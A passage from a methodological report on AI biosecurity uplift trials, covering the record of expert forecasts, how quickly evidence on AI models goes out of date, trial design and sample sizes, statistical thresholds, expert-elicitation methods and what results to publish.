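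Newspapers often removed the qualifications, as they did with the BMA's first report, but news coverage can keep them. When Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose work might contribute to a weapon, the CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), kept both the attribution to Anthropic and the word "possible".

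The Cato chapter's theory predicts a weak response to a danger when a few organisations would bear the cost of a policy and everyone would share the benefit, so it doesn't imply that people exaggerate every danger. Safeguards on AI models fit this description fairly well, because a handful of developers pay for them and the whole public is safer. Developers therefore have a reason to play down the danger. But they may also gain from a frightening announcement, which advertises a powerful model, so we can't tell from their incentives alone which way their judgements lean.

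### Can anyone fairly score these judgements?

Neither the BMA nor Graham's commission got the action it had called for, so their overblown forecasts can't be defended by saying that the warnings worked. That defence is more plausible for Lugar's experts, since the American programme to secure Soviet weapons may well have kept some of those weapons from terrorists. But the programme was more than a decade old when the experts answered, so they should have allowed for it. An expert who expects a policy to reduce a risk should give the reduced figure, or separate estimates with and without the policy.

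The objection that a few decades are too short to score forecasts of rare events is harder to answer. If the average estimates from Lugar's experts (32.6%) and the 59 experts in 2015 (57.5%) were both correct, the chance of no large biological attack in either decade would still be about 29% (0.674 × 0.425). Twenty years without such an attack are therefore evidence against the two panels' estimates, but not conclusive evidence.

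Waiting to see what happens is a very slow way to test smaller probabilities. When Parry and colleagues asked about a huge human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If these were constant annual risks, a decade without an outbreak would have a probability of 99.95% at the low end and 90% at the high end, so it would hardly favour either estimate. It would take about 300 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the low estimate by 20 to 1. One could instead trust the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial, whose median was 0.18% compared with 0.3% for everyone, but their skill at predicting how beginners fare in a laboratory may not extend to predicting what attackers will do.

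*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, while experts on biological weapons mostly have to reason about attacks that never happened. Those records should help with ordinary attacks, but they did not keep the internet experts of 2014 from going wrong when asked about something without precedent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge. It adds that different groups of experts disagree so much that even the human estimates are an uncertain baseline.

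Judgements are also easier to criticise in hindsight, when we know which arguments turned out to matter. We can partly correct for this by checking whether anybody made the argument at the time. Leitenberg objected to the bioterrorism forecasts before the commission met, three groups of physicists challenged the hafnium paper soon after it appeared, and Blackett thought the MAUD Committee's date was too early. Sverdlovsk partly fails this check. American intelligence was right about the outbreak, but the same government was probably wrong about toxins in South-East Asia, and an outsider in 1985 could not easily tell which accusation to believe. Even the critics who were right deserve some suspicion, because nearly every forecast has a critic and some will be right by luck.

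Finally, these cases are famous, and people remember panels for spectacular mistakes or successes. Historians are unlikely to have studied a committee that correctly judged some forgotten device to be at least twenty years away, and its report may still be secret. The cases can therefore show how judgements go wrong, but the share of exaggerated verdicts among them is not a reliable estimate of how often expert panels exaggerate.

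### Verdicts that expire

The obstacles to an ethnic weapon hardly changed in the decade after the BMA's deadline, but AI changes much faster. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new ones within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. Hong and colleagues published the results of the laboratory trial thirteen days later. The newest model they tested was about six months old by then, and the volunteers had been able to use it only in the last week of the trial.

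Six months is quick for this field. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of AI models published between July 2025 and July 2026. In the median study, the newest model tested was 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for papers posted online without waiting for a journal. In 35 of the 40 studies, a newer version of at least one tested model was already available, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, not at random, so the figures may not hold for AI research in general.

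A study can still be right even if the model it tested is old. Iacono distinguishes the model's age from whether a particular claim still holds, and argues that claims about what AI can do become outdated sooner than findings about how people and institutions behave. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of a set of programming problems and its successor GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the two tests used different tools. A claim that AI could solve only a third of such problems would have become false with one release, while a finding that beginners do not know what to ask may last longer.

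The answers to the four questions about a weapon also change at different rates. Whether nature allows the weapon never changes, although people's knowledge of it does. Intent and harm depend on politics, policing and medicine, which usually change over years. AI mostly affects whether a given actor could build the weapon. Historical cases are therefore a better guide to how experts reason about the other three questions than to how long a verdict about AI will last. Even the older verdicts on capability could go out of date quickly, since the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb fell from tons to kilograms in barely a year.

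Findings of no clear benefit will also probably go out of date sooner than findings of benefit. If a trial finds that a model helps novices, later models will probably help them at least as much, unless developers add safeguards or the comparison group also gains access to AI. But the next model may provide a benefit even if a trial of the current one found no clear sign of it. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that the reassuring result of the 2025 trial had begun to go out of date within about a year. Hong and colleagues had warned against using that result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do, and wrote that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

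## Methods that would improve uplift studies

AI changes so fast that researchers rarely get to correct a badly designed trial before its result goes out of date. They can avoid many of the errors described so far by making a few decisions before recruiting participants. Several 2026 papers give advice on those decisions, although they differ on how cautious the statistics should be.

### Which attacker, and what harm?

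Many failed forecasts left the attacker vague, and an uplift study can do the same. People may cite a trial with undergraduates as evidence about terrorists, or even governments, if nobody said at the start whom the undergraduates represented. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that researchers should base their definition of uplift on an explicit account of the risk, including the attacker's motives and resources. James Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants researchers to write this description before they test a model, much as economists register their analysis plans.

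Described this way, the 2025 laboratory trial tested beginners working alone for up to 156 hours in a free, fully equipped laboratory. It did not test groups that include a biologist, or beginners who first have to find a laboratory.

Uplift studies also need to define the harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, set its biological scenarios at 100 casualties or more. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Even a well-defined study covers only some of the ways to cause that harm. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on unstudied routes.

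Participants should resemble the attacker closely enough for the result to apply to real attacks. The Amazon study required participants in its biological scenarios to have taken at least one university-level course in the life sciences, but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the subject. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across four kinds of weapon.

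Whether uplift studies should test beginners is still disputed. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sides with the critics who would rather test experts, and calls for studies of realistic attackers. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and volunteers differ from them in motivation as well as skill. Cost also limits whom they can test. One of Paskov's interviewees had tested law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

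The most useful design would probably include both beginners and trained biologists and give both groups the same version of the model. OpenAI's 2024 study gave them different versions.

### A fair comparison

An internet-only group shows what people could do without AI only if its members don't use AI. This is harder to ensure than in a drug trial, where the comparison group can't easily get the drug. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed restricted laptops, staggered schedules that keep the two groups apart, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people could admit to using AI without penalty.

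A developer about to release a model may also want to know whether it adds to what people can already get from competitors. The AI developer Reflection compared a version of its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, in a small trial of written plans for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An advantage of comparing two models is that Reflection could hide which one participants had. When a trial compares having a chatbot with not having one, participants know which group they are in, and their expectations of the chatbot may affect how hard they try.

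Small increases can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. If each new model raises success by a tenth over the last one, ten releases will multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1^10). One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer that compares its model only with a rival's should therefore also run an internet-only group from time to time.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition, in which the AI works alone. In the written tests, the models often scored higher alone than novices using them did. Without the AI's own score, researchers might blame the model for a poor result when the users had rejected its correct answers. In a laboratory study the AI cannot do the bench work, but it can write a plan for experts to check.

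### Training, time and the model

Active Site gave its volunteers four hours of training in using AI, but two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that most of the experts consulted thought participants in safety tests should get training or already know the tools. It suggests training both groups, so that the training can't explain a difference between them.

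The right amount of training depends on the purpose of the trial. If researchers want to know how much AI helps a typical beginner today, a lot of coaching will make the volunteers unrepresentative. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after a year or two of practice, so four hours of training is probably too little. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning about AI.

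Late starts in the laboratory held some people back in the 2025 trial. A future trial could open every task on the first day and give ready-made cells to people who had not grown their own. This would show whether they tried and failed to produce the virus or never had time to try.

But a longer trial makes it harder to keep the AI the same. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends, so that they test a known model, though it may be out of date by then. Or they can add new models as they appear, as Active Site did, which is closer to real life but means they measure the effect of a changing mix of models. Either choice is defensible if the researchers record who used which version and when.

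Uplift studies should measure the effect of refusals separately, because a null result like RAND's in 2024 can mean either that the model was weak or that its safeguards worked. A trial with the safeguards off shows what the model could do if somebody got around them. Adding a group with the safeguards on would show how much protection they give.

### Registering, grading and counting steps

Researchers may still need to change something after registering a main outcome, as Active Site did when it lowered a pass mark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both the original and the revised analysis so readers can see whether the change mattered.

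Graders should not know which participants had AI. This is fairly easy to arrange when a machine counts cells, but written plans need human judgement, and experts disagree. In the Amazon study, two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and another expert joined if two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. But hiding the groups may not be enough, because an experienced reader can often recognise a chatbot's prose. Researchers could check by asking graders to guess which plans came from people with AI. If the guesses were much better than chance, the grading was not really blind.

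Measuring intermediate steps is useful when few people finish the whole task, as in the 2025 trial. Researchers should choose the steps beforehand and count each person once per task, by how far they got. They should also record why people failed. The reanalysis of the DNA task was possible only because the notebooks and conversations survived. Partial progress is not success, because an attacker who completes only nine of ten steps has no weapon.

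### How many people?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula for the number of people needed in each is:

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the baseline success rate and *p*₁ is the success rate with AI. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, and is 0.842 for 80% power. The square of their sum, (1.645 + 0.842)², is about 6.18.

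In the 2025 trial the baseline was 6.6%. If AI doubles it to 13.2%, reliably detecting the rise takes 6.18 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066², or about 250 people per group. Active Site had 76 or 77. If AI triples the baseline to 19.8%, the same calculation gives 78, so a trial of that size can reliably detect only a rise of about threefold or more.

| Without AI | With AI | People per group |
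|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 78 |
| 30% | 60% | 31 |

The formula is less accurate when successes are rare, and it slightly underestimates the sample size needed for the exact test that Active Site used. A standard correction raises the 250 to about 280 and the 78 to about 93. In a similar calculation after the trial, Hong and colleagues found a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 17.5%.

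Easier tasks could also save money because they need far fewer volunteers. The table shows that detecting a doubling takes only 31 people per group if 30% succeed without AI. But researchers may learn little from an easy task about people's ability to make a weapon. They could include tasks of graded difficulty. They could also run a larger pilot to measure how hard the tasks are, because Active Site's consultations and pilot testing had suggested that beginners would do much better than they did.

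### How strict should the test be?

The four methodological papers of 2026 start from different evidence and give different rules for declaring that AI has helped:

| Proposal | Based on | Rule for a positive finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Practice in medicine, psychology and other fields | False-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims |
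| Vaccaro and colleagues | Research on how people work with AI | False-alarm rate of 5%, with 95% power |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | Experts' advice and a study with 527 people | Significant at 5% after a strict correction, and a rise of at least a tenth of the scale, in two comparisons |
| Paskov and colleagues | Interviews with 16 researchers | None |

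The first two rules guard against opposite mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a false alarm in a young field could set a bad precedent. Vaccaro's team argues that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so it recommends high power and only lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 440 people per group under Vaccaro's rule, and about 470 with a 0.5% false-alarm rate and the usual 80% power. A trial that met both standards would need about 720 per group.

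Vaccaro's rule seems better suited to deciding on safeguards, because a developer can remove an unnecessary filter but can't undo an attack. The stricter rule suits a general scientific claim that others will build on. Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing a trial's estimate and interval, as both papers recommend, rather than only whether the result was significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to stop treating "no significant difference" as reassurance. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first name the largest effect they would consider harmless and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. The conclusion depends heavily on the limit chosen. They give a fivefold rise as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The interval in Active Site's main result ended at 2.62, so the trial would count as reassuring if the limit were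 a fivefold rise, but not if it were a doubling.

A fixed ratio is also a poor limit when baselines vary. AI that raised success from 40% to 100% would not reach a fivefold limit, although it would make far more people capable than AI that raised success from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would reach it. The ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro's team would treat this as a sign that AI had given people an entirely new ability, and as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. But in a trial with ten people per group, one success with AI and none without it would produce an infinite ratio, and could easily be luck. Zero successes out of ten are compatible with a true baseline of up to about 26%.

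The Amazon framework does the most to guard against false alarms. One group made plans with the model from the start, and the researchers compared its scores with those of people who had only the internet. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. AI counted as giving "material" uplift only if both comparisons passed on the same measure. In at least one of the four areas, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so a study using this rule could find no material uplift even if AI clearly helped people starting from nothing.

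Another weakness of the second comparison is that no group spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Sending half of the internet-only group back for a second day would have solved this.

The study set its criteria in advance. In all four areas, enough of the AI-assisted plans received an expert-level rating for the quality of the model's instruction to meet that criterion, but the researchers found material uplift in only one area. Good answers from a model therefore do not prove that it helps people more than the internet does.

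None of these proposals has much of a track record. *Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research. The interviews show what practitioners struggle with, but only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the study may miss problems specific to developers' own trials.

### Getting better answers from experts

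Trials can't measure intent or the harm an attack would do, so governments will still have to ask experts. The simplest improvement is to collect each expert's estimate before any discussion and let them revise it afterward, as the 2015 bioweapons survey did with the Delphi method.

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early use, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. At first the highest answer was a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. The attack never happened, so nobody found out whether the final answers were closer to the truth.

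In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments in which the answers could be checked. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

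Delphi also can't remove an error that everyone shares. Averaging cancels out many independent mistakes, but the virologists who predicted the 2025 trial mostly overestimated beginners, so averaging their answers did not help. Agreement can be misleading too, since the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues may have converged partly by copying each other. Researchers could separate copying from learning by showing half the respondents only the trial's result.

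Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they judge their own uncertainty well. In his method, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will, giving for each a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain nine of the answers is doing well, but one whose ranges contain only four is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since a wide enough range would contain any answer. Experts who score too low get no weight on the real questions.

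Abigail Colson and Cooke tested Cooke's own method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, so the test was not independent. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies when they used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result, but this favored performance weighting. When they set the weights with some of the questions and judged the result on the others, performance weighting did better in 26. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting was slightly more accurate.

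The main difficulty with scoring experts on test questions is finding suitable ones. There are no recorded AI-assisted epidemics to ask about. Laboratory trials could supply some questions, such as how many beginners will grow healthy cells, but a person who answers those well may know nothing about terrorists. The method is therefore more promising for judging what an actor could build than whether anyone would try.

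Forecasts recorded before the results arrive stop people from claiming afterwards that they knew the outcome all along, and they show which results should change minds. For example, the forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected let readers see how far experts had underestimated AI's progress on a written test.

Such forecasts would be even more useful before researchers settle the design. With the success rates that Active Site assumed, a trial needed about 75 people per group for 90% power. By the formula above, the median forecasts of 12% and 27% would have required about 115 per group, and the superforecasters' 8% and 16% about 280. The superforecasters were also too optimistic, but a trial designed around their answers would have been much more informative. Forecasts can still be wrong, though, and a group of confident experts can still persuade researchers to run a trial that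 is too small.

### Keeping up with new models

A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a serious laboratory trial takes months. METR's post about the 2025 trial therefore recommends using written tests for releases between its proposed twice-yearly trials. The trials would show how far the written tests can be trusted.

This works only if a developer can correct a mistake after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence has to come before release. The post also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since the filters take months to develop and test.

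Cost is a smaller obstacle than it appears. METR's post compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. Researchers can reuse a benchmark with each new model, but AI now outperforms experts on most benchmarks within months, and a benchmark can no longer rule out danger after that. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so letting the same volunteers use one more model adds little. Using a separate group for each model would cost more, because every group needs enough people.

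Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores and running a human trial only when the prediction crosses a set limit. Their review of public evaluations found only five that reported an uplift ratio, and those used different tasks, so there is too little data to fit a reliable prediction. Benchmark scores may also predict uplift poorly, since high scores did not translate into a clear gain in the laboratory in the 2025 trial. The approach may become practical after several years of comparable trials.

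Researchers face a similar gap between the harmless tasks they can study and the weapon they worry about. Vaccaro's team proposes measuring how alike two tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. This could show that uplift in growing one kind of cell predicts uplift in growing another, but the prediction could never be checked against an actual weapon, because nobody should run that experiment. Some uncertainty will remain however large the trials become, and METR warns in its post that trials may understate what people could do after learning to use the models well.

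### How much to publish

Outsiders can't check a study without knowing what the researchers did, but a full account of a biological trial might help an attacker. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers share their data, computer code, instructions and AI prompts. That is good advice for a study of office work, but the best answers in a study of weapons should not be posted online.

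Secrecy also has drawbacks. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave readers unsure whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether the test was multiple-choice. Vague reporting also lets errors spread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes novices with AI as "4.16 times more accurate" on written biology problems, although 4.16 was an odds ratio. Reporting the two success rates would have prevented the confusion without revealing anything dangerous.

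Most of what readers need to judge an uplift study can be published safely: the number of people in each group, their training, the time allowed, the models and safeguards, the baseline, the result with its uncertainty interval, and any changes to the plan. Researchers can withhold the participants' answers and the detailed scoring guide. Paskov's team recommends giving different readers different levels of access, so that approved specialists could see the withheld material and check whether it supports the published numbers.

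Active Site had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), each had a representative on the board. The trial's result was published in detail, so there is no sign that the funders suppressed anything, but it would be better if nobody with a financial interest could vote on whether to publish a result.

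Publicly registering a trial could reveal a sensitive design, so Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep a secure register and review each plan before the researchers collect data. If only officials could read the register, the public would not know when a developer had abandoned an awkward study. The institutes could publish a short entry for each study, with its date, sponsor, number of participants and a harmless description of the main outcome, so that outsiders would know which results to ask for.
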